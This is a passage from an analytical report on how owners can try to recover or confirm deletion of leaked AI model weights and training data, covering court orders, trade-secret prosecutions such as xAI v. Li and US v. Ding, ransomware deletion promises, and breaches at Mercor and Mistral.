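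By then Books3 had been public for almost three years. Meta had used it to train the first LLaMA, and a US court later found that Anthropic had downloaded a copy in early 2021. Copies continued to circulate by torrent. The removal probably made Books3 less convenient for new users to obtain and legally riskier to use openly, but the companies best able to exploit it had already had plenty of time to download it.

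In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that it had found abuse images in NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 pictures for training software to detect nudity. The site Academic Torrents, which had offered the dataset since 2019, removed it after the centre complained. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used NudeNet and examined 50 of them. Thirteen had used the dataset, while 29 had used the NudeNet classifier or model. The sample is small and may not be representative, but if this pattern is common, tracking down copies of a dataset will miss most of the people who depend on it, because they use a model trained on the data instead.

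### Why derived files and models last longer

People rarely use a large dataset as they received it. They select the records they need, correct errors, add labels and combine it with other data, and each step produces a file with a new hash and often a new name. If each of UK Biobank's 4,000 download projects saved five such files, a search for the original files would miss 20,000 others. When researchers are asked to delete their UK Biobank data, they may no longer think of these files as part of it.

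Controls that depend on labelling files have the same weakness. UK Biobank's platform marked the original files as non-downloadable, but a modified copy didn't inherit the mark. This is apparently how the data on Xianyu got out. A control that examined the files' contents would have had a better chance of stopping the copy. UK Biobank is now developing one, and estimates that checking every download by hand would take about 80 full-time staff.

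It can also be unclear which derived files an institution has to delete. A table showing the average blood pressure of 50,000 people reveals almost nothing about any one of them, and UK Biobank expects researchers to publish such averages. A table of each participant's predicted risk of heart disease is also derived from the data, but it still has one row per person. If a deletion request mentions only "the dataset", researchers have to decide whether that includes the second table, and it is more convenient for them to keep it.

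Even unmodified copies can survive a sincere attempt to delete them. A university may keep automatic backups for years, and the researcher who deletes the working copy may not have access to them. This also affects volunteers who change their minds about taking part. By 22 May 2026, 158 participants had confirmed that they were withdrawing from UK Biobank, and most of them chose to end all further use of their data. UK Biobank can delete its own records of these people, but not the records in a copy it can't find.

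Deleting a dataset does not change the models already trained on it. A model is often smaller than its dataset and ready to use, so people have more reason to keep it. Its weights usually contain no readable copy of the records, but a model can memorise some of its training data and repeat it when given the right prompt. The Oversight Committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that people could extract participant records from models trained on them, and called for a faster review of the risk.

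A model that predicts only a disease risk reveals far less of its training data than one that generates whole patient records. But an institution could delete every data file, truthfully confirm that it had done so, and still have a model that reproduces some of the records. Anyone requesting deletion therefore needs to ask about trained models as well as data files.

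## Court orders and prosecutions against known holders

An owner who can name the person holding its files can go to court. A judge can order that person to hand over devices, disclose passwords and answer questions under oath, and can fine or jail them for refusing.

The main American statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It protects information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret, and that is valuable because competitors don't generally know it and can't readily get it by proper means. The definition doesn't require a human author, so it avoids the main objection to copyright in weights. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lists model weights and training data among its trade secrets in its *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer.

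### How a civil case recovers files

A civil case starts with evidence of copying, usually access logs. The owner has to persuade a judge that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that an order would be fair to the other side and the public. The judge can then issue a temporary restraining order within days to preserve the status quo until a fuller hearing.

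The order typically forbids the holder to use, share or delete the files. Deletion is the eventual aim, but wiping a laptop would also destroy evidence of where else the files went. The holder instead surrenders devices and account passwords to a forensic examiner, who makes an image of each disk, which is a copy of every bit on it, including the space that deleted files used to occupy.

The examiner searches the forensic image for the owner's files and for traces of other copies, such as a record that someone plugged in a USB drive or logged in to a storage account. These traces are often more useful than the files because they can lead to copies the holder hasn't mentioned. The examiner then deletes the owner's material from the original devices and accounts, but normally keeps the image as evidence until the case ends. The image also contains the owner's material, so someone has to destroy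 it afterward.

During the examination, the holder swears a statement, under penalty of perjury, listing every place the files have been and everyone who received them. The owner still has to judge how far a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden copy. Suppose the owner puts that chance at 20% and thinks an examination would find traces of a hidden copy, if there is one, 70% of the time. If the examiner finds nothing, the chance falls to 7%. If the holder has withheld the most important account, so that the examination would find traces just 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 15%.

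Someone who disobeys the order is in contempt of court. A judge can fine them for each day of delay, or jail them until they comply. These penalties work well against someone who is hiding a password, but are useless if the person has really forgotten it.

The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes a recent case in which a defendant gave a technical account of how he had complied with a restraining order but admitted that he had no technical expertise. The judge called this "self-evidently problematic" and ordered the defendants to explain why they were not in contempt for resisting the examination of one device. The firm also warns that courts may treat continued access by a person's AI agents as that person's own access. Someone who deletes a file but leaves a copy that their AI agent can still use may therefore be in breach of the order.

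### Seizure without notice

An ordinary order usually gives the holder some warning, and a file takes seconds to hide. The Defend Trade Secrets Act therefore also lets a judge send US marshals to seize property before the holder knows about the case. The statute, which Holland & Knight's *Examining Ex Parte Pre-Trial Seizures Under DTSA* quotes, allows this "only in extraordinary circumstances". The owner has to show all of the following:

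- An ordinary order would be inadequate, because the holder would evade or ignore it.
- Immediate and irreparable injury will occur without a seizure.
- Refusing the seizure would harm the owner more than granting it would harm the holder, and substantially more than it would harm anyone else.
- The owner is likely to prove that the information is a trade secret and that the holder took it, or conspired to take it, by improper means.
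- The holder actually has the secret and the property to be seized.
- The application describes the property with reasonable particularity and, as far as is reasonable, its location.
- The holder would destroy, move or hide the property if warned.
- The owner has not publicised the request.

The court keeps whatever the marshals take and must hold a hearing within seven days. A holder who suffers a wrongful or excessive seizure can claim damages.

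Few trade secret owners request ex parte seizure under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA). The law firm Finnegan (2020) counted fewer than 20 requests by April 2020, about half of them successful. Mondaq's *The DTSA Turns Ten* puts the number of cases under the Act at more than 9,500 in its first decade. If owners filed these evenly over the ten years, about 0.5% of the cases in Finnegan's period involved a request for seizure. The true figures could be higher, because IPWatchdog's *Ex Parte Seizures Five Years After the Enactment of the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2021) warns that counts may miss sealed applications. The pattern seems to have lasted, as Pulido, Mitchell and Rieder's *DTSA Data Shows Hidden Value Of Ex Parte Seizure Filings* (May 2026) described the remedy as "sparingly sought and rarely granted".

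The first requirement is probably the hardest. Orrick's *Courts Still Heavily Favor Rule 65 TROs Over DTSA Ex Parte Seizures* (2017) found judges highly reluctant to order a seizure unless the holder had already disobeyed a restraining order. By then a dishonest holder has had plenty of time to make another copy. Seizure also works better for laptops than for online storage, because after a marshal takes the holder's computer, the holder can still log in from another one.

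### xAI v. Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped train its model, Grok. xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025, three days before he resigned, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. xAI says he had accepted a job at OpenAI before he resigned. OpenAI later said in a court filing that it made the offer on 28 July, the day he resigned, and that he accepted by 1 August. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that the accusation covers the company's "entire code base", so the dispute is mainly about source code.

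On his last day, 1 August, Li signed a certificate that he had returned all of xAI's documents. Ten days later, xAI found the upload in a routine review of security logs and sent him a letter demanding the files. According to xAI, he changed the password of the main storage account that day. He then met the company's lawyers twice, with his own lawyer present, and admitted in a handwritten statement that he had taken files and covered his tracks.

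Li let xAI hold two laptops and a phone. On 18 August he signed an agreement that allowed a forensic expert to copy his devices and accounts, and xAI to delete whatever it found. xAI says the passwords he supplied didn't include the new one for the main account, which he said he couldn't remember. It also says its examination of his devices found other accounts he hadn't disclosed, some of them containing xAI material. If this is right, the signed certificate was worthless, and the examination was useful mainly for showing how much was still missing.

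xAI sued on 28 August. Judge Rita Lin granted a restraining order on 2 September, 39 days after the alleged copying. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) is unusually thorough, and a good model for an owner of stolen weights, since it also bans the use of any "copies, derivatives, or materials created therefrom". Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a trade-secret lawyer's running account of the case, records what happened next.

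| What the judge ordered | What happened |
|---|---|
| Surrender all personal devices and online storage for up to 14 days | The FBI had already seized three phones, several computers and a flash drive on 27 August |
| Provide all passwords, and help to reset any forgotten ones | Li objected that complying could incriminate him |
| List every place where xAI's files had been | Same objection |
| Answer written questions and testify under oath | On 9 September the judge let him refuse question by question |
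| Delete or alter nothing | No breach reported |
| Do no generative AI work for a competitor until xAI confirmed that its files were gone | OpenAI withdrew its job offer |

The order had some gaps. It covered only devices and accounts that Li had created or used since joining xAI, which is reasonable but would miss an old account that a friend used on his behalf. It also let him buy new devices as long as he moved nothing onto them from the old ones, which is fair to someone who needs a phone but hard to police.

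The larger obstacle was the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. Li's lawyers argued that identifying his devices and accounts would give prosecutors a link in their chain of evidence. A civil court may hold a defendant's silence against them, which can help the owner win damages but doesn't help it find a file. Prosecutors can overcome this obstacle by granting immunity for the answers, but that makes a conviction harder. Calling in the police can therefore make retrieval harder. Agents can seize devices by surprise, as they did here, but the risk of prosecution gives the only person who knows where all the copies are a strong reason to stay silent.

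The judge also let xAI seek records from third parties such as storage companies, which doesn't require Li's cooperation. Beck Reed Riden's account doesn't mention any confirmation that every copy is gone. The public evidence shows partial retrieval at best, even though within six weeks xAI had a known holder, a reported written confession, a signed agreement and a court order.

### When the files may have reached a competitor

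xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had encouraged Li and another engineer to bring xAI's secrets with them. Judge Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She accepted for the purposes of the ruling that the two had moved source code to their own devices, but found "no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged them to do so", as quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI’s lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. xAI tried again, and the judge dismissed the new version in June without allowing another attempt, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

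xAI's lawyers had argued that they couldn't have evidence of encouragement before discovery, the stage at which each side must disclose its internal records. This is a real difficulty for retrieval. An owner who suspects that a competitor has its files needs a plausible account of what the competitor did before a court will order the disclosure that could confirm it. California law makes this harder because possessing a secret isn't enough, and neither is the likelihood that an employee will use it in a new job.

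The restraining order against Li also weakened xAI's case against OpenAI, because he never started work there and xAI couldn't argue that OpenAI had used what he allegedly took. Beck Reed Riden presents this as a tactical trade-off, which it is for an owner seeking damages, but an owner trying to limit copies is clearly better off keeping the suspected holder out of a competitor's offices.

Courts sometimes infer from a company's fast progress that it used stolen material. In 2019 a judge granted an injunction to WeRide, a self-driving car company, against a start-up founded by its former chief executive. The start-up had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after a former WeRide employee left, and WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The defendants later destroyed evidence, and in 2020 the judge struck out their defence as a punishment.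 The ruling helped WeRide win, but it couldn't restore the records of who else had received the code.

An owner whose weights were stolen would have an easier time than xAI on this point. If a competitor had fine-tuned the stolen model, comparing the weights would probably reveal it, so the owner would need only one well-chosen disclosure order. Source code for training a model leaves no comparable trace in the finished weights.

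### United States v. Ding

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI supercomputers. The files described how to build and run these machines, which train large models. Prosecutors didn't accuse him of taking a model's weights.

According to the indictment of March 2024, Ding pasted the contents of Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A search for the original files' hashes would have missed the PDFs. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files. The count had risen to more than 1,000 by the second indictment, in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

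The indictment also says that in December 2023, when a Google investigator questioned Ding about some uploads, he signed a statement that he had deleted any company material in his possession. San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports trial evidence that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer that month, less than two weeks before resigning. By then he had founded a company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

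On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but upheld the trade secret convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding, while copying the files, had known or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a Chinese talent programme months after the copying ended.

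When ruling on whether Ding had worked for a government, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that at sentencing on 1 September, the judge called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, though the judge was deciding a different question each time.

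Ding was sentenced to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and must pay Google nearly $190,000. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing.

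The FBI searched Ding's home in January 2024 and used a warrant to obtain the contents of his cloud account, where it found the first 500 files. This gave investigators their own copies, and they also took away the copies they knew about. But the files had been in an online account for up to 20 months, and anyone with the password could have downloaded them from anywhere. Ding travelled to China and met investors there during that time.

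A conviction doesn't establish whether other copies exist, because the jury doesn't need to decide that. To convict someone of stealing a trade secret, prosecutors must prove that the defendant took it improperly, knew it was proprietary, intended to benefit someone other than the owner and knew the owner would be harmed. They must also prove that the information was a trade secret and related to a product or service in interstate or international commerce. A defendant can be guilty whether they have deleted every copy or still have some hidden. The sentence may usefully deter other engineers from stealing, but it doesn't recover the files already taken.

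Prosecutors can do more to retrieve weights and data before a trial than after it. A defendant who hopes for a lighter sentence has a reason to identify every account and recipient, and investigators can check much of what the defendant tells them. This incentive mostly disappears after sentencing. Judges can still impose searches as a condition of supervised release, but only until the supervision ends.

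### Orders against people nobody can name

Courts in England, Ireland and Australia will also issue orders against "persons unknown", identified only by what they did, such as breaking into a named company's computers on a given date. The modern English practice dates from 2003, when the publisher of Harry Potter got an order against whoever was offering newspapers stolen copies of the next book in the series. The owner usually sends the order to hackers through the channel they used to demand a ransom.

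The legal basis is normally breach of confidence, so the owner doesn't have to prove that it holds a copyright. This would be a considerable advantage to the owner in a case about leaked weights.

Hackers who have already committed several crimes are unlikely to obey a court order, but the order is still useful because other people will. In England, anyone who learns of a temporary injunction and knowingly defeats its purpose can be in contempt, even if they aren't a party to the case. In *PML v Person(s) Unknown* (2018), a hacker demanded £300,000 in bitcoin from a company and began posting its documents online. The hosting companies blocked the documents after receiving the court's order. Newspapers, search engines and reputable security firms generally comply too, as do most people who downloaded a file out of curiosity and then receive a solicitor's letter.

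Ireland's Health Service Executive, which runs the country's public hospitals, got such an order on 20 May 2021, six days after a ransomware attack shut down its computers. By then, some of the stolen files were on VirusTotal, a Google-owned service where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to check. Paying subscribers, who can download what others upload, downloaded the health service's files 23 times before VirusTotal removed them on 25 May.

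The health service then needed to identify these subscribers. Irish and English courts can order a company that has innocently become mixed up in wrongdoing to identify the people responsible. This is called a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, after a 1974 English case. The applicant must present good evidence of a wrong and show that the company was involved in it and that the order is necessary and proportionate. VirusTotal's owners didn't oppose the request but wanted a court order before handing over personal details. The High Court ordered them to provide the email addresses, phone numbers, internet addresses and postal addresses they had for the people who uploaded or downloaded the files.

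This is close to the best case for a leak to strangers. The files were on one service, which kept records, and its subscribers were mostly security professionals with reputations to protect. Even so, the order produced only contact details, and the health service still had to get each copy deleted. If each of 23 downloaders had an independent 95% chance of deleting every copy they held, the chance that none remained would be 31%. The thieves also had their own copies. In December 2021 Irish police gave the health service a copy of the stolen data that US authorities had obtained. This helped the health service work out whose records the thieves had taken, but it did not show that the thieves had no other copies.

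A more recent Australian case shows the limits of these orders. In mid-2025, hackers stole the details of 5.7 million customers of the airline Qantas. On 17 July the company announced that the Supreme Court of New South Wales had forbidden anyone to access, use or publish the data. The hackers published it on 11 October, after a ransom deadline passed. The order was still in force, so Australian news outlets and websites could not legally repost the files. This probably kept the files away from many casual readers, but it did not stop criminals from downloading them.

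Orders like this can also restrict people who are trying to help. A security researcher who wants to tell customers whether their details are in the leak has to look at the data first, and the order may forbid it. Owners can, and probably should, ask the court to allow such uses.

### Naming people who share a torrent

Disclosure orders are harder to use against a torrent, because no single company has a list of downloaders. The owner can record the internet addresses of people sharing the files, but then needs each internet provider to identify the customers behind them. In 2015 the company behind the film *Dallas Buyers Club* persuaded an Australian judge to order providers to identify the customers behind 4,726 addresses. Before the names could be released, the judge required the company to have its planned letters to customers approved and to post a bond of A$600,000 in case it demanded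 too much. The company gave up the following year without receiving the names.

An AI company could afford the bond and might ask for deletion instead of money, which a judge would find more sympathetic. But some of the addresses would belong to privacy services that keep no records, and the people the company was most worried about would probably be using those services.

In the United States, an injunction binds the parties, their agents and people who knowingly act together with them, so it usually doesn't reach an unconnected website. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects websites from most claims over what their users post. It has an exception for intellectual property, but Congress excluded the Defend Trade Secrets Act from that exception. A US host that leaves up a trade secret is therefore usually safe, but it may owe damages if it ignores a copyright notice.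 This gives owners of leaked weights a strong incentive to send copyright notices, even when their copyright is doubtful.

### When publication ends the secret

Trade-secret law protects only secrets, so a leak can destroy the owner's trade-secret rights. The leading American case is *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*. In October 1999 someone posted DeCSS, a short program that defeated the encryption on DVDs. The association that licensed the encryption sued Andrew Bunner and others who had republished the program, and in January 2000 a California judge ordered them to take it down.

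The state's Supreme Court held in 2003 that such an order need not violate freedom of speech if the information was still a trade secret. It sent the case back to a lower court to check, and in 2004 that court found that hundreds of people had probably copied the program before the injunction, so there was little left to protect. The lower court added that publishing a secret online doesn't always end its secrecy, for instance when the publication is "sufficiently obscure or transient or otherwise limited" that competitors don't generally learn of the secret.

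By this test, weights that sat on an obscure web page for two hours, with logs showing four downloads, would probably still be secret, so a court could order the four downloaders to delete them. Weights that have circulated by torrent for a week, as LLaMA's did, would probably no longer be secret. The owner therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to act quickly. Bunner's opponents took more than three months to get their first order.

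A drawback of this rule is that a thief can destroy the owner's rights simply by posting the files, as an American judge noted in 1995 in a dispute over Church of Scientology texts that a critic had put online. The drawback is limited because the thief remains liable for the theft, and courts can stop them from exploiting the head start they gained. The rule benefits strangers, and after a wide leak there are too many of them for a court order to restore secrecy anyway.

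An owner could also argue that weights differ from DeCSS, a program people printed on T-shirts, because nobody "knows" 65 billion numbers in the ordinary sense and most people who download them lack the hardware to use them properly. I doubt this would succeed after a popular torrent. The test concerns people who could profit from the information, and a competing AI company has the hardware and can run the weights without understanding the numbers. A better argument is that leaked weights don't reveal everything, since the training data, code and methods may stay secret.

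A privacy claim over personal data can survive publication, but an AI developer has no such claim for its weights. In *PJS v News Group Newspapers* (2016), the UK Supreme Court kept an injunction protecting a celebrity's identity even though American publications and many websites had already named him. The court reasoned that further publication in England would still distress him and his children. A hospital whose patient records are already widely available online can therefore still ask an English court to stop a newspaper from printing them.

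A stranger who downloads widely leaked weights may face neither a trade-secret claim nor a clear copyright claim, and never signed the developer's contract. Large companies would probably still avoid the files because they wouldn't want to test this in court, but an individual with a copy at home faces little legal risk.

### Where enforcement stops

American courts can reach some conduct abroad. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against DMARC Advisor, a Dutch company, because part of the wrongdoing had happened in the United States. According to Debevoise's *Trade Secrets Spotlight Newsletter* (2026), the company had obtained secret data from American servers, gone beyond the agreed use, put the data into competing software and targeted American customers. A foreigner who takes weights from an American data centre would probably meet the same requirement.

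Whether holders obey a court order depends on what they stand to lose. In April 2024 an American judge fined Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had stolen Motorola's trade secrets, $1 million a day and banned it from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world until it dropped a related lawsuit in China. Hytera, which sold radios in the United States and wanted to continue, dropped the lawsuit within days. A laboratory with no American customers, staff or bank accounts could ignore the same order, and a government agency certainly would.

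The owner can sue where the holder lives if the courts there will order a search and the owner has strong enough evidence. This seems worth trying against a company in a friendly country, but it is less promising when the local government wants the technology. A lawsuit may also confirm publicly that the files are genuine.

In October 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Sanctions can make it harder for a company to raise money, buy chips or find foreign partners, and so reduce what it can do with stolen files. They don't require anyone in China to submit a computer for inspection, and a company already under sanctions has less to gain by deleting the files unless the US government offers to lift the sanctions in return.

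## Paying for deletion and checking that it happened

An owner who can't reach a holder through the courts can still offer money. In an extortion case, the thieves usually demand it before the owner offers, and promise to delete the files in return. Paying can be illegal, since the US Treasury can penalise anyone who pays a sanctioned group, even unknowingly. If the payment is lawful, the owner has to decide how much the promise is worth.

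### Why nobody can prove a deletion

The holder of a file cannot prove on their own that they have deleted every copy, because someone who kept one could sign the same statement, film the same folder being emptied, and hand over the same wiped laptop. Proving possession is much easier, because the holder only has to show a part of the file that the owner picks at random.

A video of a deletion is evidence about one copy at most. On many disks, ordinary deletion removes only the index entry, and recovery software can read the contents until something overwrites them. The files in the video may also be decoys. Coveware, a company that negotiates with extortionists for their victims, reported in 2020 that a group called Conti had shown victims fake files as proof of deletion.

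Computer scientists have partly solved the problem of checking deletion on a single device. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a "proof of secure erasure", in which the owner sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, leaving no room for the old file. The owner then requests a response that the device can produce only if it has stored all the random data. The method assumes that the owner knows exactly how much memory the device has and that the device can't get help from another machine. It was designed for small embedded devices, and a thief can defeat it by keeping a copy of the file on a second drive.

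Even the memory assumption is doubtful for an ordinary laptop. Solid-state drives commonly reserve about 7% of their capacity where the user can't reach it. On a one-terabyte drive that is 70 gigabytes, enough that someone who tampered with the drive's firmware could hide a heavily quantised copy of gpt-oss-120b there from the test.

In practice, owners have to rely on evidence that the holder doesn't fully control:

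| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of devices and accounts | No copy on the ones inspected, and often traces of copying to others | Devices and accounts that nobody mentioned |
| Access logs from the place where the holder stored the files | How many times someone downloaded them, and from where | Copies made after a download, or before the logs begin |
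| A short list of people with access | How many people the owner has to question | Whether the list is complete |
| A holder with a job, a business or a reputation to lose | A reason to tell the truth | Forgotten copies, and lies the holder expects nobody to discover |

Combining these checks helps less than one might hope, because they tend to miss the same copies. If the holder has hidden a copy on a device that nobody has mentioned and that left no trace elsewhere, the owner will not find it by inspecting everything else a second time.

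### What criminals did after victims paid

The best evidence on whether criminals delete stolen data after being paid comes from LockBit, for several years the most active ransomware group. Ransomware groups encrypt a victim's files and charge for the key, and most now also steal the files and charge for deleting them. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency and its foreign partners took over LockBit's servers and found data belonging to victims who had paid. A US indictment unsealed that May alleged that the group's leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, had kept such data after promising to delete it.

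This evidence is unusually good because investigators looked at the thieves' own storage, which almost never happens, so it doesn't depend on a victim noticing anything. But the agency did not say how many paying victims' files it had looked for or how many it had found, so the seizure shows that LockBit broke its promise to some of them but not how often.

In December 2024, hackers stole data on tens of millions of students and teachers from PowerSchool, an American company whose software stores school records. PowerSchool paid them and received a video that appeared to show them deleting the files. In May 2025, someone began sending ransom demands to individual school districts, including Toronto's, and PowerSchool said samples of the data matched what was stolen in December. Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old student, pleaded guilty over the original theft, but his conviction doesn't establish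 how many other people had the files.

The later demands went to schools, which had not negotiated the first deal and had no say in whether to trust it. A company that stores other people's data can pay for a promise of deletion, but its customers bear much of the risk that the promise is false.

The hackers who promised to delete data stolen from Change Healthcare, which processes medical bills for much of the United States, may not have been able to do so because someone else had a copy. The ransomware group BlackCat worked with affiliates, independent hackers who broke into companies and shared the ransom. In March 2024 BlackCat, which ran the negotiation, took about $22 million from Change's parent company, UnitedHealth, and shut down. The affiliate said it was never paid its share and still had four terabytes of the data. By April a different group, RansomHub, was demanding money for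 what appeared to be the same files and posting samples.

Coveware's 2020 report contains similar cases. Victims of a group called Sodinokibi paid and faced new demands over the same data a few weeks later. Netwalker and Mespinoza published files from companies that had paid to keep them private.

### What the payment figures can tell an owner

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often criminals cheat, because they include only those that became public. Victims who pay twice have good reason to keep quiet, which makes cheating look rarer than it is. Victims whose data stays private have nothing to report, and may not know whether the thieves deleted the data or just haven't used it. Their silence makes cheating look more common than it is, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

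CrowdStrike, a security company, surveyed 1,100 security and technology managers in 2025 and reported that 83% of the organisations that had paid a ransom were attacked again, and that 93% had data stolen anyway. Neither figure measures how often a group broke a promise to delete data. A second attack may have come from an unrelated group that exploited the same security weakness, and the thieves may have stolen the data before the victim paid. To show that paying attracts further attacks, the survey would also need to compare payers with similar victims who refused. CrowdStrike sells protection against ransomware, which is more a reason to treat its numbers with caution than to dismiss them.

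Coveware's figures on payment are more useful, since it sees the negotiations directly. In the third quarter of 2025, 23% of the victims it dealt with paid, down from 85% at the start of 2019. Better backups can explain much of that fall, because a company that can restore its systems doesn't need the decryption key. But they can't explain why only 19% paid when the thieves had stolen data without encrypting anything. Those victims were offered only a promise to delete the data. The sample consists of victims who hired a professional negotiator, though, and these negotiators tend to advise against paying for deletion. It may also miss companies that panic and pay on the first day.

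Like a search that finds no public copies, a year of silence after paying only slightly lowers the chance that a copy exists, because thieves can keep one for years without using it.

### The case for trusting a reputation

Some negotiators and economists argue that established groups do mostly keep their word, because their income depends on it. Suppose a group collects $500,000 from each of 20 victims a year, or $10 million. If it publicly betrays one of them, and a quarter of future victims then refuse to pay, it loses $2.5 million a year. Cheating pays only if

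g > q × L,

where g is the gain from using the data again, q is the chance that future victims find out, and L is the income the group would then lose. If a second demand would bring in $500,000 on average and victims were sure to hear about it, a group that planned to operate for another year would do better to leave the victim alone.

This argument is sound for publication, and it probably explains why groups don't routinely publish files after being paid, but it is much weaker for deletion. Publishing the files makes q close to 1, but keeping them quietly on a server makes it close to zero, so reputation gives the group hardly any reason to delete them. LockBit's behaviour fits this well. The agencies that seized its servers reported that it had kept data from victims who paid, which those victims could not have detected, but did not report that it had routinely published that data.

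The argument also assumes that the group expects to stay in business. If the group in the example expects to close in a month, breaking its promise costs it only about $200,000, and the second demand becomes profitable. Groups often close because police seize their servers or the members fall out, and they can reopen under a new name. BlackCat valued its reputation less than one $22 million payment. Stolen weights or training data may stay useful for years after a group closes, and whoever ends up with its disks never promised to delete the files.

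Paying for full retrieval therefore makes little sense, but an owner might reasonably pay to delay publication, for instance to gain a few weeks to change passwords and warn people.

### Mercor and Mistral

Mercor pays doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In late March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free tool for connecting software to AI services. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor had confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected and that outside forensic experts were investigating. Another group, Lapsus$, said it had Mercor's data and published samples that looked like internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

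Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The article presents the total as Mercor's own finding but attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers. Nolan treats the total as the attackers' claim, which seems safer because Lapsus$ was trying to sell the data and had a reason to exaggerate, and the samples show only that it had some of what it advertised.

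Mercor should be able to check whether four terabytes left its systems, because a transfer of that size would take nearly nine hours over a one-gigabit connection and is hard to miss in logs that cover the right systems. Publishing such a check would also help Mercor's customers, whose interests differ from its own. Meta was less worried about contractors' identity documents than about what the files might reveal about how it selects and labels training data. It suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated without stopping its projects. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, but was telling investors it could raise money at twice its previous valuation.

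The Next Web reports that Lapsus$ began auctioning the data. A buyer would presumably pay more to be the only one with the files, but has the same problem of proof because it can't confirm that the seller has deleted its copy or won't sell another. No sale, ransom payment or deletion has been publicly confirmed. The group that got into Claude Mythos Preview in April used details from the Mercor breach to guess where the model was, so at least some of the information had reached other people. The published samples may have been all the group needed.

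TeamPCP was also behind a smaller theft at Mistral. In May 2026 it offered nearly 450 of Mistral's code repositories for $25,000 and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them within a week. ForkLog's *A fake OpenAI repository spread an infostealer, Mistral AI faced extortion* (2026), relaying BleepingComputer's report, says the group claimed to have nearly five gigabytes of internal material used for training, fine-tuning, testing and experiments. Mistral confirmed that attackers had compromised its code-management system but said the affected data was not part of its core source code.

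The price is about $56 per repository. That fits Mistral's account that the material was peripheral, but it could also mean the thieves wanted a quick sale or had trouble convincing buyers. The threat to publish should have lowered the price further, since a buyer could wait a week and get the files for free. The obvious buyer is the victim, which would be paying to keep the files from being published.

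| | Mercor | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by the company | It was affected by the LiteLLM attack | Attackers compromised its code-management system |
| Claimed by the attackers | Up to 4 terabytes, including source code and database records | Nearly 450 repositories, about 5 gigabytes |
| Published | Samples | Threatened; no confirmed release |
| Sold | Reportedly auctioned; no confirmed buyer | Offered for $25,000; no confirmed buyer |
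| Removed or deleted | No confirmation | No confirmation |

On this evidence, neither company has retrieved anything. The files aren't necessarily circulating widely, and Mistral's may have gone to a single buyer or to nobody. But an owner can't assume a copy is gone just because its last known holder has stopped talking about it.

### Certificates from Cambridge Analytica

Businesses and researchers have more to lose from a broken promise than anonymous criminals do, and the owner knows where to find them. This probably makes their assurances more reliable on average, but Facebook's experience with Cambridge Analytica shows that an assurance means little if the holder doesn't expect anyone to check it.

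In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users, by Facebook's later estimate. He passed much of it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. After the Guardian reported this in December 2015, Facebook told those involved to delete the data and certify that they had. Over the next year and a half, Facebook collected signed certificates from Kogan, from the former Cambridge Analytica employee Christopher Wylie and from the company's side. Wylie later said that he only had to tick a box, sign the form and return it, and that nobody checked.

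In March 2018 the New York Times reported that it had seen some of the raw data. A former employee told the newspaper that Cambridge Analytica's servers had recently held hundreds of gigabytes of it. If that is right, the company's certificate of deletion was false, or became false when somebody restored a copy. By then, more than two years had passed since Facebook first asked for deletion, so an inspection was much less likely to find where else the data had gone.

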